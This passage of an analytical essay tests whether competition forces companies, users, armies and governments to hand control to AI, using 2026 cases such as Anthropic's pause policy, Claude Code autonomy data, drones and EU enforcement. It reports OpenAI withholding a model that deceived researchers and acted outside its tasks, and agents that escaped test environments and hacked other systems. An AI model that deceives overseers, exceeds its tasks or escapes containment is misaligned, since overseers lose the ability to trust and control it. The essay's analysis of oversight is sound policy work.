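2. They delegate more where competition is fiercer.
3. Those that keep people in charge lose customers, money or battles.
4. Decision-makers delegate even though they have said they would rather not.

Claims of having acted reluctantly deserve the least weight, because competitors are convenient to blame. Suppose 90% of companies that had no choice would blame competition, but so would 60% of companies that had other reasons. Someone who thought it 50% likely that competition had left a company no choice should raise that estimate only to 60% after hearing the company blame competition.

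### Anthropic stops promising to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a published policy on catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

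Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company's statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

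Anthropic gave up a safeguard that it says it would like the whole industry to have, which fits the rivalry argument. The rest of the evidence fits less well. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", though it considers that situation likely enough to prepare for. It had not announced any pause under the old policy, so nobody knows how much business it would have lost by pausing. The company acted on a forecast of what rivals would do, much as the governments Dafoe describes prepare for wars that have not started. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks that "competitive pressures" oversimplifies the reasons but "doesn't seem wrong", and reports that many outsiders consider the change a broken commitment.

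Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with promises that depend on what its competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
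| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with one careless competitor. If two companies both promised to match careful competitors, neither would have to become careful first, though each would have to stay careful once the other was. The promise that applies to a clear leader avoids this problem but can last only as long as the lead, so a company three months ahead could delay for about three months. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four times and kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

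Dropping a promise to pause is also different from handing control to AI. In the same policy, Anthropic plans for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and promises to supervise its research more closely if it has such models. It intends to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and concerning behaviour by staff or AI systems. People would then remain in control only if they could tell whether the AI was searching the logs reliably.

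Rivalry limited what Anthropic could achieve by withholding a model. In April 2026 it was keeping its Mythos model from the public because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5, which was about as good at cyberattacks or slightly worse, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI trained the public version to refuse dangerous requests and gave fuller access to users it had vetted. By November 2026 Anthropic was doing much the same, according to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. It sold a model to the public with strong safeguards and let cybersecurity and biomedical organisations apply for a version of the same model with fewer. Anthropic may have followed OpenAI, or it may have built safeguards that it trusted.

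### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models about two weeks later. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that on 28 September the company confirmed it would not release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

People had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI therefore withheld a product designed to let its customers delegate more, even though it was under about as much competitive pressure as any company in the world.

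A competitive determinist can reply that OpenAI gave up little, because customers don't want software that lies to them. That is probably right, but it means that competition sometimes rewards keeping control of AI. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have fallen far behind its competitors. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) placed roughly level with Anthropic's best public model on an index that combines many benchmarks.

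But the delay lasted only weeks, and OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime, so the case can't show whether a company could afford to hold back for a year with nothing new to offer.

### Who steers the code at Google DeepMind?

AI companies have early access to the best models and compete intensely, so their own engineering departments should be among the first places where people lose control. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research as a whole, and that people remained involved even though AI was automating some parts of it. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

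The 88% figure is a poor measure of control. An engineer who types one instruction and accepts 2,000 lines of code has steered the change but may not have understood it. Some of the other 12% may be routine updates that automatic tests check and anyone can reverse. Better measures would be how often human reviewers reject or correct the AI's work, and whether they find mistakes planted to test them.

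Less than two months later the company's account sounded different. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, said a major factor in its recent progress was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. AI agents already controlled part of the computing power used to develop the next models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

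Both accounts could be accurate, because AI may help engineers finish and release models sooner without making research as a whole much faster. The accounts also had different audiences, since a safety report has to reassure regulators and a chief executive has to impress customers and recruits.

Kavukcuoglu stressed that humans will keep oversight. Google is clearly delegating more tasks to AI, and its industry is very competitive, but none of this evidence connects its decisions to a particular move by a rival. If Google kept publishing the share of changes that need a person, researchers could check whether that share fell faster after competitors released stronger models.

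### How much freedom do users give coding agents?

Customers of these companies also have to decide how closely to supervise AI. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes that setting. Anthropic studied what users did and published the results in February 2026.

New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. The figure was above 40% for people who had used it at least 750 times, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. If interruptions were independent and equally likely on each turn, an experienced user would interrupt at least once in 85% of 20-turn sessions, and a newer user in 64%.

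Many experienced users seem to have stopped approving an agent's actions in advance and instead watch it and step in. By the strict definition, they have not delegated control if they can notice a mistake and stop the agent before it does harm. That is realistic when the agent is editing a draft of a program, but much less so when it can delete a customer database in a second.

The longest runs are harder to monitor. The summary reports that runs at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth, even when Anthropic released a new model. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the study, explains that Anthropic inferred that users were giving its models less freedom than the models could already handle, a difference it calls a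 "deployment overhang".

If competition quickly punished anyone who supervised AI more than necessary, this overhang should have been small. But Anthropic earns more when customers use its agents more, so it has an interest in telling them that they can safely supervise the agents less. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promote a similar message. If sellers have to encourage customers to delegate, competition is probably not yet forcing those customers to do so.

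The comparison between new and experienced users also has a selection problem, because people who dislike letting an agent work alone may stop using it before their 750th session. It does not separate programmers in fiercely competitive industries from those in sheltered ones either. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25%. This shows that people were giving the agent more valuable work, but they may have supervised it just as closely.

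### Drones that lose their pilots

The rivalry argument should be strongest in war. In Ukraine, a pilot usually flies a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. Enemy jamming can cut the radio link, as can hills and buildings when the drone descends. Developers have therefore fitted some drones with small computers that can finish an attack alone. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the computer tracks it and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres.

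Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about 1.3 drones for each hit instead of six or seven. These are rough estimates, not the results of a controlled trial, but even half the improvement would matter to an army short of drones and pilots.

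This case fits the idea of forced delegation better than anything at the AI companies. The change was a response to enemy jamming, it helps most where jamming is heaviest, and a unit without it wastes drones and exposes its pilots for longer. But officials were not reluctant. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous attack drones were "a logical and inevitable next step".

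The pilot hands over very little control in such an attack, because a person has already chosen the target. At 90 kilometres an hour a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds, and nobody can call it off in that time if the link has failed. Soldiers have used missiles that guide themselves once fired, such as the American Javelin, since the 1990s. A drone that searched an area and chose its own targets would have much more control. The maker of the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, told New Scientist in 2023 that the drone had carried out such attacks on a small scale.

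Engineers also found a way to keep the pilot connected. In 2024, Russia began using large numbers of drones that unwind a very thin optical fibre behind them, and Ukraine copied them. Jamming does not affect a signal inside a fibre, so the pilot can see and steer until impact. The reel adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and the drone cannot fly further than the fibre's length, but both armies still adopted the design widely.

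The fibre counts against step 3, the claim that no supervised arrangement competes as well. Jamming forced both armies to solve a communications problem, and letting a computer finish the attack was only one solution. Like the air tyre on the low-wheeled bicycle, the fibre removed much of a trade-off that had looked unavoidable. But every drone still needs its own pilot. Cables would not help one soldier direct fifty drones at once, and an enemy that managed this could attack with far more drones than it had pilots.

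### What governments say about human control

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must review most weapons that would select and attack targets by themselves, before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Rivalry could therefore weaken oversight without any change to the directive, because officials under pressure could accept less human judgment or treat more needs as urgent.

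In early 2026 the department, under Pete Hegseth, wanted AI companies to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. On 27 February, three days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night, and Anthropic later went to court.

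Anthropic held out and was punished for it, but it lost the business because a powerful customer objected to its terms, not because a rival had a better product. OpenAI said that its agreement also kept people responsible for the use of force, so it is unclear how much control the department gained by changing suppliers. Competition between states was involved in the sense that the department justified moving fast partly by pointing to foreign rivals. Even so, officials chose to use their buying power against a restriction, and other officials could use it to require one.

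The episode also complicates Anthropic's explanation for ending its promise to pause. The company said it could not hold back if its competitors did not, yet in the same week it kept a restriction that cost it government contracts.

In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

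This is weaker than what the two countries affirmed two years earlier on a narrower subject. In November 2024 the White House said that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Involved" is also vague. An officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour from a list is involved in each decision, but can review them no better than the employee who signs off thousands of loans a day can review those loans.

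The Shenzhen statements put both governments' preferences on record. If either later fields weapons that act without human involvement and says the other left it no choice, critics will at least know what it had said it wanted. But the statements don't provide for inspections, so each government still has to guess what the other is building.

### Are the rules of competition changing?

Step 4 of the rivalry argument, the claim that nobody can change the rules of competition in time, concerns regulators more than companies. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow down alone unless regulators act. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in a newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including senior people at all the major Western laboratories, signed a statement asking the US government to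 help pace AI progress. Executives can benefit from calling for rules they expect nobody to pass, but it is less clear how junior engineers would benefit from signing the statement.

American law can make it harder for companies to slow AI development together. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

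This lawsuit may fail, but it shows that part of the pressure to compete comes from law. Antitrust rules exist to stop companies from agreeing to give customers less, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Congress could make an exception, but most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal one and preferred guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026).

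The European Union has gone furthest in changing the rules. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

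A fine of this size might not change a company's choice by itself. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If the company expects a 20% chance of paying that, the expected cost is €120 million, so a risky shortcut worth €200 million would still be profitable. Losing access to the European market would cost much more. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers the companies' testing, which would exempt much of what AI companies do with their most capable models before release.

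The timing supports both sides of the argument over step 4. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so getting these powers took more than five years. The Act also requires that people be able to oversee and stop AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those requirements by up to 16 months, partly because technical standards were late and partly to ease the burden on European companies. Worries about competitiveness can therefore delay rules that would limit competition.

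On the other hand, a company's voluntary restraint can lead to binding rules. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's original one served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic has since loosened its policy, but it can't repeal those laws. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that wants to sell there, including American and Chinese ones, but it excludes military uses such as the drones over Ukraine.

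### Do firms have their own reasons to keep control?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to slow AI down even without new laws. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing an AI method from building products with it and from getting people to change how they work. The last takes longest, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They predict that people will spend a growing share of their work controlling AI, and they think companies have commercial reasons to want this, because an AI system that nobody controls makes too many expensive mistakes. Control can include audits, monitoring, limits on what a system may access and automatic cut-offs, and it doesn't require a person to approve every action.

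OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra fits this argument well, as does the history of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended its permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, while its more cautious competitor Waymo expanded. The market and the regulator together removed the less careful company. But Waymo's cars have no driver either, so competition rewarded reliability rather than human control.

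Companies also have less commercial reason to keep control as AI improves. Suppose it costs $50 to have a person review an AI decision, a mistake costs the company $10,000, and the reviewer catches every mistake. Review is worth the money if the AI is wrong more than once in 200 decisions. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, review prevents an average loss of $100 per decision. If it is wrong in 0.2% of cases, review prevents an average loss of only $20, and the company saves money by dropping it. The company will drop review even sooner if other people bear most of the $10,000, unless the law makes the company pay. Narayanan and Kapoor favour regulation as well as market incentives, and this arithmetic suggests that control will depend more on regulation over time.

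Kapoor and Narayanan updated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They now call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where someone can verify the answer and on open-ended ones.

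That difference offers another explanation for why programmers delegate so much. Software companies compete hard, but programs are also unusually easy to check by running tests. If delegation depends mainly on how easy the work is to check, it should spread to other checkable work even in industries with little competition, and stay rare in open-ended work even in highly competitive ones. Epoch AI's November results support the prediction about open-ended work. None of the six recent models it tested met the standard it expects of its own employees on any task drawn from its work. A research firm that replaced its staff with these models would therefore have done worse, regardless of what its rivals did.

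Slow change is consistent with the rivalry argument, which includes no claim about how fast firms and states will delegate. The pace mostly affects step 4, because legislators who need five years to pass a law have a better chance of acting in time if companies need twenty to reorganise. Armies at war are the main exception, since they reorganise in months.

### Will people resist, and can they?

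Jedlička adds organised opposition, which explanations based on rivalry and on slow-moving institutions both leave out. He examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both contain many feedback loops, but he reads all of them as reinforcing the trend. As people lose influence, it becomes easier to take more from them, and they never notice and push back hard enough to matter.

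Jedlička thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers struck in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. He points out that AI now threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union has a long tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, while China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI.

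People can also act before a technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. The effect would be the opposite of the one in Merton's bank example, because a prediction that people will lose control could lead them to prevent that loss. The employees' appeal to the US government is a small example of this kind of reaction, though it hasn't yet redirected AI development.

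Jedlička identifies ways events could change course but does not estimate how strong any of them are. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power. Workers whose incomes depend on AI companies may also defend those companies against opponents, and resistance within one country does not remove its foreign rivals.

The main reply to him is that opposition works through leverage, which people lose as AI replaces them. Hollywood's writers won limits on AI after a 148-day strike because the studios needed scripts. In 1812 the British government used about 12,000 soldiers against the machine-breakers and needed them to obey. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with AI-run security forces would not have to worry about soldiers disobeying, so even a revolution might fail.

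A simple model, which neither side uses, shows what they disagree about. Let *x* be the share of decisions that a society has delegated to AI. Delegation spreads by imitation and competition at a rate *r*, while opponents reverse a fraction *k* of the delegated decisions each year, so that

dx/dt = r·x(1 − x) − k·x.

If *r* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.2, delegation rises and then stops at 1 − k/r, or 60%. This is roughly the future Jedlička has in mind, in which the two sides reach some balance. Now suppose that opponents' strength shrinks in proportion to the decisions that people still make. The equation becomes

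dx/dt = (r − k)·x(1 − x).

Delegation no longer levels off before reaching 100%. Opposition only slows it, so that going from 1% to 50% takes about 15 years instead of about 9. But if *k* is larger than *r* at the start, delegation never spreads in either version. The reply about leverage therefore explains why late opposition may fail, but it doesn't show that early opposition must fail.

People also have leverage that doesn't depend on their work. An unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's, and a court can stop a company even if its employees have no bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a government has less reason to respect its citizens' votes once it no longer needs their taxes or service. That may be true, but we can't tell from the events of 2026, because no state had yet replaced enough of its workers, officials and soldiers to do without them.
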